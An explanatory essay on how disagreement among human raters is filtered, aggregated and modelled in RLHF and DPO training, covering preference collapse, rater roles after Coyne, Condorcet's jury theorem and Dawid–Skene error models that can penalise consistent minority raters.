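# Disagreement among raters in AI training: error to remove or moral difference to keep

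## What happens to disagreeing labels when a language model is trained?

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then adjust it using the judgements of raters (also called "annotators" or "labelers" in many papers), who read its outputs and mark which ones are more helpful, more truthful or less harmful.

Raters often disagree. One may have misread the prompt or missed a factual mistake, but raters also want different things from an answer and hold different views about what is offensive or wrong. Training usually works towards a single target, so a procedure has to combine several judgements into one label, score or policy, a step called aggregation. Aggregation determines how much influence a dissenting rater has on the finished model, and in most training pipelines that influence is small.

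### From comparisons to a score

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The company hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The team used these pairs to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The language model then generated responses, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning shifted the language model towards responses that scored higher.

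To get from "this rater preferred A" to a number, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as follows, with r for the score of a response:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

The right-hand side equals σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) is the logistic function, so the probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

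Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log σ(r_winner − r_loser)

The loss is 0.31 if the winner scores 1 point higher than the loser, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. The formula includes only a winner and a loser, so it omits ties and the strength of a preference.

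In the reinforcement learning stage, developers maximise the expected value of the reward model's score, r, minus a penalty. The penalty is a weight, β, times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their starting values. It keeps the model near the kind of text that the reward model scores accurately. At the optimum, the probability of each response is its starting probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

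That solution gives the ideal model in terms of the scores. Rafailov and colleagues inverted it to give the scores in terms of the model's own probabilities, so a developer can put those probabilities straight into the Bradley–Terry loss and skip the separate reward model. This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), changes the computation a good deal but keeps the assumption about how raters choose.

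### How often raters disagree

The raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues called these rates quite high, but they are hard to interpret because different patterns of disagreement can produce the same rate. Raters would agree about 72.6% of the time if they split about 84 to 16 on every pair, or if they were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly divided on the other 55%.

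Two raters who chose between two options by tossing coins would agree about half the time, so measures of inter-rater agreement correct for chance. Cohen's kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If chance agreement were 50%, the 72.6% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.45. For graded answers, quadratic weighted kappa counts a large difference between two raters much more heavily than a small one. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance and works with any number of raters.

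In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured agreement among raters in two datasets where several people had judged each pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, who could call one response significantly or slightly better, or call the two tied. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each, who scored the responses separately, so a rater's preference is the difference between their two scores. The quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, raters preferred opposite responses and at least one preference was more than slight. The researchers attribute more of this disagreement to taste and unclear prompts than to mistakes.

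### Labels that never reach the training run

Filtering and aggregation remove much of the disagreement before training starts. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) treats aggregation as a separate step between collecting judgements and fitting the reward model, but filtering can begin earlier, with the choice of raters. When OpenAI recruited raters for InstructGPT, it applied a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with its own researchers. Anthropic reported in a paper from the same year that it did not filter raters by agreement and removed only a few whose work was very poor. The two companies therefore collected judgements from differently selected groups of raters.

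Most InstructGPT comparisons were each labelled by only one contractor, because of cost. These labels can't show disagreement, because no one else rated the same comparison. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that repeated labelling could show where contractors differ, and that in those cases "aligning to the average labeler preference may not be desirable".

When several people label the same item, developers can delete the labels that disagree. The first public release of HelpSteer2 is an unusually well-documented example. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that three raters scored each response on a five-point scale, and two more joined when the helpfulness scores were more than two points apart. The dataset includes only the three sets of scores that agreed most. NVIDIA's vendor also removed the work of raters whom it considered untrustworthy or who regularly disagreed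 with others. Finally, the team dropped every pair on which the remaining raters differed by more than two points, about 10% of the samples. Together with ordinary quality checks, this filtering excluded about half of the annotations.

The kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 and then to 0.791. These figures are for scores of single responses, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.389 for preferences between two responses. Clearer guidelines account for some of the improvement. But deleting the scores that disagree raises measured agreement whether or not those scores were wrong, and Wang and colleagues noted that such differences can come from "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences". They chose the two-point threshold as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise.

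Data filtering can also remove disagreement after the raters have finished. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of how to curate preference datasets, includes a filter that removes every pair in which a reward model scores the rejected response at least as high as the chosen one. The filter is meant to remove inconsistencies that make DPO unstable. It removes mislabelled pairs, but if the reward model has learned the majority's taste, it also removes correctly recorded minority preferences.

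Disagreeing labels that are kept are usually merged by majority vote. If three raters choose A and two choose B, the dataset records only that A won, as it would if all five had chosen A. Averaging the votes, with A counted as 1 and B as 0, gives 0.6, which shows that the result was close. Averaging scores is less informative, because scores of 3, 3 and 3 have the same average as scores of 1, 3 and 5. According to Zhang and colleagues, public preference datasets before theirs either had one rater per item or had already merged the labels, so outsiders could not study the disagreement.

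It is hard to tell how the large laboratories handle disagreeing labels today. Wang and colleagues complained in 2024 that most models came with little information about their preference data. Meta, for instance, disclosed that Llama 2 used more than a million comparisons but gave few details. Coyne finds that technical reports often give only partial justification, or none, for choices about raters and aggregation. The laboratory pipelines he examines in most detail come from papers published between 2019 and 2022.

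### What the loss does with a 60/40 split

Suppose a developer keeps every label. Five raters compare responses A and B, and three of them prefer A.

When raters' labels are combined by majority vote, the training data records only that A beat B, and the loss is −log σ(d), where d is A's score minus B's. The loss is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.05 at 3, and 0.007 at 5. Because it keeps falling as the gap grows, training pushes the predicted probability that A is better towards 1 until something stops it, such as the end of the run or the influence of other comparisons.

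With all five labels, the average loss is

−0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d)

and this does have a lowest point, where σ(d) = 0.6. The gap there is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training on the averaged vote of 0.6 gives the same answer. So far the dissenters have made a difference: the reward model now gives A a slight edge, where the majority label would have driven the gap up without limit.

The next step is reinforcement learning. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to produce A or B, and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1. The formula for the best solution gives odds of A against B of exp(0.41/0.1), which is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. When the trained model produces one of the two responses, it produces A about 98% of the time, even though two in five raters preferred B.

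The same arithmetic for other splits and other weights, with equal starting probabilities throughout:

| Raters who prefer A | Score gap | Share of A at weight 1 | Share of A at weight 0.5 | Share of A at weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 94% | over 99.99% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the trained model reproduces the raters' split only if the penalty for moving away from the starting model has a weight of 1 and the starting model is equally likely to give either response. With no penalty, the model always gives the majority's response, even if the majority is only 51%. They call the near-total loss of the minority's response "preference collapse", and it can happen even when the reward model captures the raters' preferences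 perfectly.

Equal starting probabilities are also rare. In pairs of responses that Xiao and colleagues sampled from Llama-2-7B, one was usually far more probable than the other from the start, perhaps because longer responses are less probable. This imbalance can also work against the majority. If the starting model produces A once for every nine times it produces B, and 60% of raters prefer A, then training with a weight of 1 leads to a model that produces A only 14% of the time. These figures describe the result of full optimisation. Developers often stop earlier, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

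Some sharpening can be useful. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about it but should not assert it in half of its answers. For a question of fact, the 98% may be an improvement on the 60%. Unfortunately, the same arithmetic applies when raters differ about manners or morals.

DPO also reaches 98% if it trains on all five labels. If it trains only on the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the probability of B approaches zero, regardless of the penalty's weight. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) cites a related warning from Azar and colleagues that DPO can constrain the model too little, so that it gives the same response every time.

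### A divided public and a hesitant rater

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60/40 split means that response A is slightly better than response B. That is a sensible interpretation if one person finds the two nearly equal and would pick A six times in ten. But a group in which sixty people would always pick A and forty would always pick B produces the same split, and therefore the same score gap of 0.41, even though nobody in the group is hesitating.

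In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's judgement but is not an input to the reward model. This includes the rater's identity, because developers pool the labels anonymously, as well as passing inattention. Both enter their mathematics through the same average, so a reward model that gives each response one score cannot separate them. (They also prove that, when there are many responses to compare, the fitted scores rank them by a voting rule called the Borda count.) A model that nearly always gives A does little harm to the hesitant rater, but it gives the forty people who always prefer B the wrong answer nearly every time, and the score gap does not show how much they mind.

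The assumption behind pooling raters' labels is seldom written down. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes it as the belief that each person has a preference, the task captures it, and aggregation recovers the true signal when raters disagree. A current textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), lists disagreement alongside mistakes under "label noise", though it treats ambiguous preferences as a separate problem and accepts that some tasks have no single correct preference. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) still describes the typical pipeline as one reward model fitted to pooled judgements.

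Real reward models do worse than the five-rater example suggests. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on MultiPref and measured the average probability each model gave to the response it scored higher in new pairs. With merged labels, the average was 0.79 where raters had agreed and 0.80 where their preferences diverged. Training on every individual label lowered these averages to 0.67 and 0.66, so the model became less confident on both kinds of pair but no better at distinguishing them. On HelpSteer2, confidence was a little lower for divided pairs. But when the researchers used small score gaps to identify pairs with significantly diverging preferences, the results on both datasets were slightly worse than guessing.

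In the worked example, training can freely set a separate score for A and for B. A real reward model has to score responses it has never seen, after training on only a few labels for each of thousands of prompts. It probably learns what raters generally like far better than which responses divide them. Keeping every label in the dataset is therefore not enough to preserve the disagreement if the model trained on them can return only one number for each response.

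## What are raters being asked to supply?

Whether losing two dissenting labels out of five matters depends on why the developer wanted the labels. Coyne, of the University of Toronto, distinguishes three possible roles for a rater: extending the designers' judgement, supplying evidence, or exercising authority.

### Extension, evidence and authority

In the extension role, raters stand in for the system's designers. The designers can't read hundreds of thousands of responses, so they hire others to judge as they would. A designer who thinks a rater got a case wrong has no reason not to overrule the label, because it was only an estimate of the designer's own view.

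When a label serves as evidence, it gives designers a reason to change their minds. It may be about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or about what a community believes, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive.

In the authority role, a label gives designers a reason to act even if it doesn't change their minds. Raters have this authority because they represent the public, and they don't have to show that they are correct. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". A party that loses a vote in parliament hasn't made a factual mistake, but the law still applies to it.

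Suppose five raters read a joke about a religious ceremony, and two of them call it offensive. Under extension, at least two of the five have misjudged what the designers think, and the designers can read the joke and say which. The majority could be wrong, so voting is useful only if it brings labels closer to the designers' view. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that taking the most common label from three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. On another set of summaries, however, the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so even they did not have a single judgement for raters to extend.

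If the five labels are evidence about a community, all five may be accurate. Together they suggest that about 40% of people would find the joke offensive, and deleting the two dissenting labels would lower that estimate to zero. Five raters are far too few, though, and a developer would need a random sample of about 370 to be reasonably confident of getting within five percentage points of the true figure.

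By contrast, when raters are giving evidence about a fact, the reasoning of Condorcet's jury theorem supports using the majority's answer. If each rater independently has a 70% chance of being right about a dose, the majority of five raters is right about 84% of the time. But the size of the majority is worth recording even when one side is simply wrong. If the two possible answers were equally likely beforehand, a three-to-two majority has only a 70% chance of being right, the same as a single rater, while a unanimous group has an almost 99% chance.

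If the raters have the authority to decide, the joke is acceptable by three votes to two, and no one has made an error. The losing side may still have a complaint if it loses every time. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to justify when people vote on many issues and have other chances to win.

### How the role changes the pipeline

Coyne derives different rules for each role, treating evidence about facts separately from evidence about a community's views:

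| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | "Which best fits company policy?" | Agreement with the designers' labels, or among raters | Majority label |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Is this true, given what you know? | Agreement among raters | Majority label is usually enough |
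| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither kind of agreement | Share of raters on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither kind of agreement | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

The column on checking labels conflicts most with normal practice. Suppose a community divides 60/40 on every question in a survey, and the raters are a random sample of it who never make mistakes. Two raters will agree 52% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance, so Cohen's kappa is zero and the survey is worthless by the usual measure. If a developer then removes dissenters to raise agreement, the survey becomes less representative of the community.

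### The role of raters in published work

Early RLHF projects mostly used raters to apply the researchers' judgement to more examples. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers gave the labelling company Scale AI about 100 example comparisons of their own, but acknowledged that many such comparisons have no clear right answer.

Ouyang and colleagues continued this approach with InstructGPT, writing that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and screened raters for agreement on both rankings and which text to flag as sensitive. They also told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

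However, Ouyang and colleagues listed the researchers' preferences as only one of several influences. They also named the preferences of the raters, which the instructions and pay had affected, and those of OpenAI's customers, who supplied most of the prompts. They did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences. They even suggested giving more weight to raters from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group, which makes little sense if raters only extend the designers' views. Coyne's classification of InstructGPT as extension fits how the raters were hired and trained better than it fits the paper's discussion of preferences.

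Later reviews of the field describe extension almost as a default. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) presents disagreement between researchers and raters as a mismatch that training, instructions and feedback can reduce. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists two standard ways to screen raters, by their agreement with each other and by their agreement with experts.

Anthropic instead let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit" (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The researchers selected raters mainly for how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, and hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for less checking. Raters and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time.

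Coyne classifies this as evidence, but it fits that category only loosely. When Anthropic assessed its raters, about 20 people had produced around 80% of the data. They were too few to represent a public, and Anthropic had not chosen them for expertise in any subject. Bai and colleagues also said they were testing a training technique and had avoided the question of how a deployed model should behave. Later that year Anthropic reduced the raters' role. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), people still judged helpfulness, but a language model judged harmlessness using principles that Anthropic had written.

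Coyne's main example of the authority role is *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), which lets a developer choose the mix of people whose predicted labels decide each case. Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries for detecting toxic comments. These juries had 2.9 times the original dataset's share of non-White members, and they changed 14% of the classifications. The method makes the developer's choice of jurors visible, which is valuable, but the authority remains with the developer. The jurors never see the new comments, because a model predicts how they would label them.

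### When the roles get mixed

Raters can fill some roles together. A designer may want to know what the community thinks, and raters then extend the designer's judgement by providing evidence about the community. Raters can also supply both evidence and authority, as jurors do. People accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because of how the court selected the jurors. But raters cannot both extend the designer's judgement and supply authority, because raters whom designers select and correct for agreement are not independent of those designers.

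Coyne describes three ways a pipeline can fail by mixing roles. One is self-defeat, where one part of the pipeline undermines the purpose of another. For example, a developer who wants to learn about community standards might hire only people who match the designers' answers on at least 75 of 100 test questions, 30 of which are matters of outlook. A careful applicant with the opposite outlook to the designers scores 70 and fails, while a careless one who shares their outlook and makes 20 mistakes scores 80 and passes. The test therefore screens out views on community standards that the developer wanted to learn about.

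Coyne finds milder cases in real pipelines. OpenAI sought knowledge that the researchers lacked by asking applicants which topics and cultural groups they could identify sensitive speech for, but it also selected applicants for agreement with the researchers. Coyne also criticises Anthropic for diluting its raters' independent judgement by discussing hard cases with them on Slack. That criticism is less well supported, because Bai and colleagues say in their description of rater recruitment that the Slack channel was for ensuring fair pay and letting raters report problems.

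Fragmentation occurs when unclear instructions lead raters to answer different questions. One rater applies company policy, another applies a personal standard, and a third guesses what most people would think. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain low agreement between raters, but offers no measurements. The InstructGPT instructions for final evaluations define "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" at length, but for borderline cases they ask which output the rater would rather receive, and they end by recommending "your best judgment". All 19 raters who answered OpenAI's survey said the instructions were clear. This is only weak evidence against Coyne's suggestion, since raters can each be confident in a different interpretation. Giving the same comparisons to groups of raters with differently worded instructions could test the suggestion.

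Misattribution occurs when a developer's public description of the process doesn't match what it did. For example, a company might choose raters who agree with its staff, then announce that representative members of the public decided what its model may say. The public would then hold the raters partly responsible for decisions the company had made itself. Ouyang and colleagues avoided this by stating that their own preferences had shaped the model.

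### Separate pipelines for separate questions

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into dimensions and choosing a role for raters in each. The designers can decide whether a model sounds excited or neutral, because a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks to people. Raters provide evidence about facts when the question is about medical doses, and about community standards when it is about swear words in popular songs. Coyne gives raters authority over political controversies, including whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer.

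In the election example, whether raters should decide depends on how the question is described. Who won is a fact that raters' votes cannot change. Coyne argues that refusing to answer raises a separate question of democratic legitimacy. Someone who thinks a model should always state well-established facts would not have raters vote on whether it should refuse.

Moral questions raise the same difficulty. If there is a correct answer about whether a response is wrong, raters can supply evidence about it, and some may be better judges than others. If reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, Coyne rules out evidence, which leaves extension or authority. A developer can't tell from the labels which situation applies, because raters can split 60/40 on a hard question with a correct answer or on a question without one.

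Separate pipelines also need someone to decide how much each dimension counts. Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that reward models trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. Training on a mixture worked better, but the researchers chose the mixture. Coyne replies that a single reward score already contains hidden weights, and that developers can ask whether designers, evidence or the public should settle the weights too. That is a fair defence of splitting the task, but it leaves open how much each dimension should count, which is the most contested decision.

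### Can a paid rater have authority?

Coyne accepts that doing the job does not in itself give a lone rater authority. A group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the designers consent to it. The argument draws on philosophers who favour choosing political representatives by lot.

One objection is that raters can't have authority over the company because they answer to it. Coyne replies that organisations can create bodies with power over themselves, as governments do when they set up independent agencies. Raters can be paid and still have authority, as legislators and jurors do. It matters more that the company can dismiss a rater, delete a label or retrain the model without anyone outside knowing. The raters are only advising the company if it can withdraw its consent to their authority whenever it dislikes a result.

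Another objection is that raters usually say whether a response is harmful or helpful, which sounds like evidence rather than a decision. Coyne answers that in hard, open-ended cases it is a decision. But a rater who thinks she is giving an opinion about one response has not knowingly voted on how a model should treat its users. If she were asked whether the system should be able to produce the response, she would at least know what is at stake.

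Random selection meets some of the conditions for authority. It gives everyone in a population the same chance of being chosen, and a large sample will roughly reflect the population's views. But it does not show that the population has accepted the procedure, and Coyne concedes that only the designers have consented to it. It also does not settle whether the relevant population is a model's users, one country, or everyone the model affects.

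Actual rater pools have not come close to meeting the condition. Of the InstructGPT raters who answered the survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35. Most comparisons had only one rater, so even a random pool would have left each of those decisions to a single person.

The case for authority is stronger when the public decides on general rules instead of individual labels. Bai and colleagues suggested that an independent organisation could create preference data under governance that gives more of society a say. Coyne discusses a variation on constitutional AI in which a representative outside body chooses the principles and a language model applies them. Members of such a body can know what they are deciding and discuss it before voting. Raters for ordinary preference datasets have no comparable mandate. Their labels may be good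 evidence of what people think, but a 60/40 split among them does not entitle a developer to give everyone the answer that the 60% prefer.

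## When is it right to treat disagreement as error?

Some of the questions that raters answer are factual, such as whether a response exceeds the 200-word limit in its prompt. If five raters split three to two on that question, at least two of them have miscounted, and their disagreement doesn't reflect a difference in values. A developer who treated both answers as equally valid would be training the model on something false.

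Raters also make mistakes on questions that have no such check, and a developer can't learn what people value from the disagreement these mistakes cause. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, cites a finding by Abercrombie and colleagues that raters gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time across four language tasks. The survey also lists fatigue, the order of the items, and rushing to earn more as sources of disagreement. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets whose creators had flagged low-effort raters, or "spammers", who made up 19 of 123 raters in one and 40 of 207 in the other.

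### What a majority vote can correct

In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for correcting mistakes by voting. His jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter picks the correct option with the same probability, p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows, approaching 100%.

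The 84% given earlier for five raters who are each right 70% of the time is the sum of the chances that exactly three, four or all five of them are right:

10(0.7)³(0.3)² + 5(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

The same sum for other cases gives:

| Chance that each rater is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 11 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 92% |
| 60% | 68% | 75% |
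| 40% | 32% | 25% |

The bottom row shows that if a response contains a plausible falsehood that fools 60% of raters, hiring six more raters makes the label more likely to be wrong.

Independence is also a demanding condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that voters who never communicate can still fail together, because they see the same evidence and share the same background. Raters, for example, all read the same fluent paragraph with an invented reference in it. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on five items out of six, but only 20% of the time on a misleading sixth. Their average accuracy is 70%, but a majority of five is right 79% of the time, compared with 84% if each rater were independently right 70% of the time on every item. Adding more raters can't raise the majority's accuracy above about 83%.

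The theorem also requires that something make one option correct before anyone votes. Facts about the world do this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a moral standard that a society had already constructed could too, although it is controversial whether moral questions have correct answers at all. A company's written rule can also do this when raters stand in for its designers. Judgements of taste may have no correct answer, in which case a larger majority is no closer to the truth.

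### Estimating which raters to trust

Majority voting gives every rater the same weight. In *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers*, McCluskey, Enshaei and Hasan (2021) point out that two inaccurate raters who tend to agree with each other will usually outvote one accurate rater. A developer could weight votes by each rater's accuracy, but measuring accuracy seems to require the true labels the developer is trying to find.

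Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, offered a way round this for patient records, where the true answer may never be available. Their method estimates the labels and the raters' accuracy together:

1. Guess the true label of every item, usually by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's labels with the guesses. This gives a table of error rates for each rater, called a confusion matrix, which shows for example how often the rater answers "harmless" when the guess is "offensive". Count how common each label is overall.
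3. Use these figures to recalculate the probability of each possible label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

Step 3 is an application of Bayes' rule. For each possible true label t,

P(t given the raters' labels) ∝ (overall frequency of t) × (product, over the raters, of each one's probability of giving the label they gave if t is true)

Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, and true and false claims are equally common. The accurate rater marks a claim true and the others mark it false. "True" scores 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and "false" scores 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The claim therefore has an 80% chance of being true, so the method overrules the majority.

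The multiplication is valid only under strong assumptions. Every item must have one true label. According to *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), each rater must also behave the same way throughout, and raters' errors must be independent once the true label is fixed. The basic method further assumes that nothing about an item except its true label affects a rater's answer, so it can't account for unusually difficult items. When raters' errors are not independent, the method becomes overconfident. If three raters who are each right 80% of the time agree, it gives their answer a 98% probability of being correct, but if all three relied on the same misleading website, their agreement is little more evidence than one rater's answer.

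*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model a "simplified version of reality" but also a workhorse of the field. Researchers have extended it in many ways, such as by including the difficulty of each item. Hovy and colleagues published one widely used descendant, MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), in 2013. As Fleisig and colleagues explain it, MACE gives each rater a competence score, which is the probability that they give the correct label on any item. The rest of the time, the rater is "spamming" and answers from a personal habit, such as always clicking "no". MACE therefore treats every label as either the truth or spam.

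### How a consistent minority comes to look unreliable

Suppose five raters label 100 posts. Forty are plainly offensive and 30 are plainly harmless. The remaining 30 contain a reclaimed slur, an insult that members of the targeted group now use among themselves in a friendly way. Four raters label these 30 offensive, but the fifth, who belongs to the group, labels them harmless. All five agree on the other 70.

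The majority vote in step 1 marks 70 posts offensive. Measured against those labels in step 2, the fifth rater has missed 30 of the 70, an error rate of 43%, and the other four have made no mistakes. Step 3 produces the same labels as step 1, so the procedure stops. The error rate appears to confirm the majority's view of the slur, but it was calculated from labels that already reflected that view.

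The low score also affects posts that have nothing to do with the slur. If the other four raters split evenly on a new post and the fifth says "harmless", a majority vote would mark it harmless. Under Dawid–Skene, if the other four have small and equal error rates, their votes cancel out. The fifth rater's discounted vote then only just offsets the higher overall frequency of offensive posts, so the two labels come out about equally likely.

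In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 raters whose real opinions they knew, with 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. Each of 500 items received five labels. As the researchers increased the share of items on which the groups disagreed, majority voting, Dawid–Skene and MACE kept recovering the majority's opinion but grew steadily worse at recovering the minority's. This was unavoidable because these methods return only one label per item. MACE's estimates of the raters' competence had a correlation of only 0.58 with their true competence, so a developer who relied on MACE could dismiss careful raters. The correlation was 0.81 for the researchers' own model, also called NUTMEG, which allows each group its own true label.

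Giving each group its own correct answer does not fully solve the problem. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 Black, LGBTQIA+ and women raters about posts containing slurs that their own communities had reclaimed. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.06 and 0.21, so raters within each community agreed only a little more than chance. The groups were small and not meant to be representative, but the result is a reason to doubt that any group reads a slur in one way. Some of the disagreement may come from missing information. In Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, raters judged each post twice, once as if a member of the targeted group had written it and once as if an outsider had. Raters who see only the text have to guess who wrote it, and those who guess differently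 will disagree even if they share standards.

Error models are also not very good at catching spammers. Fleisig and colleagues used three methods, MACE, CrowdTruth and average agreement between raters, to remove the lowest-scoring raters from their two datasets. In one dataset, no method ever classified spammers more accurately than removing nobody. In the other, MACE and average agreement helped while they removed only a few per cent of raters. Beyond about 5%, every method moved the average label further from that of the genuine raters. Most spammers gave a spread of answers much like everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to give one fixed answer, and someone who always picks the most common answer agrees with the majority more often than an honest dissenter does.

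### The reply from factual questions

A defender of the error view can point out that the same arithmetic gives the right result if, instead of the slur, 30 responses contain the claim that antibiotics cure colds. Four raters mark them wrong, and the fifth, who believes the claim, marks them correct. The fifth rater again gets an error rate of 43%, but this time deserves it, and should lose influence over other medical questions. Keeping those labels as a perspective would lead to bad advice for users.

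The reply works, but the two tables of votes are identical, so whoever uses the method must decide separately whether an item has a true answer. Even for factual items, the method works only if the initial majority is mostly right. If four lay raters share a misconception about a drug and the fifth rater is a pharmacist, the method gives the pharmacist's votes less weight.

Trusted labels can remove the circularity. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid–Skene to combine labels from two language models, and set the starting error rates from 400 items that people had already labelled. A developer could do the same for medical claims with a pharmacist's answers to a few hundred questions. For the reclaimed slur, though, someone must first decide whose answers to trust, which is the matter in dispute.

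Treating disagreement as error best suits tasks where answers can be checked in principle, even if checking every item is impractical. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* mentions classifying astronomical images and estimating the error rates of bioinformatics algorithms. In language-model training, comparable questions include whether a cited article exists, whether a summary contradicts its source, and whether a response is in the language the user asked for. The approach suits judgments of offensiveness only if raters are applying a definite written rule, and it does not suit preferences for warmer or shorter answers at all.

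The method also requires raters to label many of the same items, so it is of little use for a dataset like InstructGPT's, where most comparisons had one rater. McCluskey and colleagues found that Dawid–Skene was likely to beat a simple majority vote only for certain combinations of number of raters, expertise, label options and sample size.

### Error models for preference data

Recent work has nevertheless applied error models to preferences. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) extends the Bradley–Terry model with a measure of each rater's commitment. A rater with a commitment of 1 chooses as the standard model predicts, and a rater with a commitment of 0 picks at random. Golden questions, whose answers the developer already knows, help check whether a rater is trying. The model still gives each response a single ideal score for all raters, so a careful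 rater with unusual tastes could look like someone who isn't trying.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply a Dawid–Skene-style procedure to MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They assume that each comparison has a "latent true preference", which can be for either response or a tie, and estimate a confusion matrix for each rater. They drop pairs whose estimated true label is a tie, and reduce the training loss on the remaining pairs when reliable raters disagree. If raters are equally reliable and the method's scaling constant is 1, a unanimous pair counts about 1.7 times as much as a three-to-two split. Ordinary DPO on majority labels would weight the two pairs equally.

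The method often improved results. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO on MultiPref had a 43.7% win rate against an older GPT-4 model on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests. Using reliability estimates raised this to 46.6%. Most other scores also rose, though some fell slightly, including a Qwen model's score on the same benchmark, which went from 78.2% to 77.1%. Simply dropping the pairs raters felt least confident about raised the Llama model's win rate to 45.2%, about half the gain from reliability estimates.

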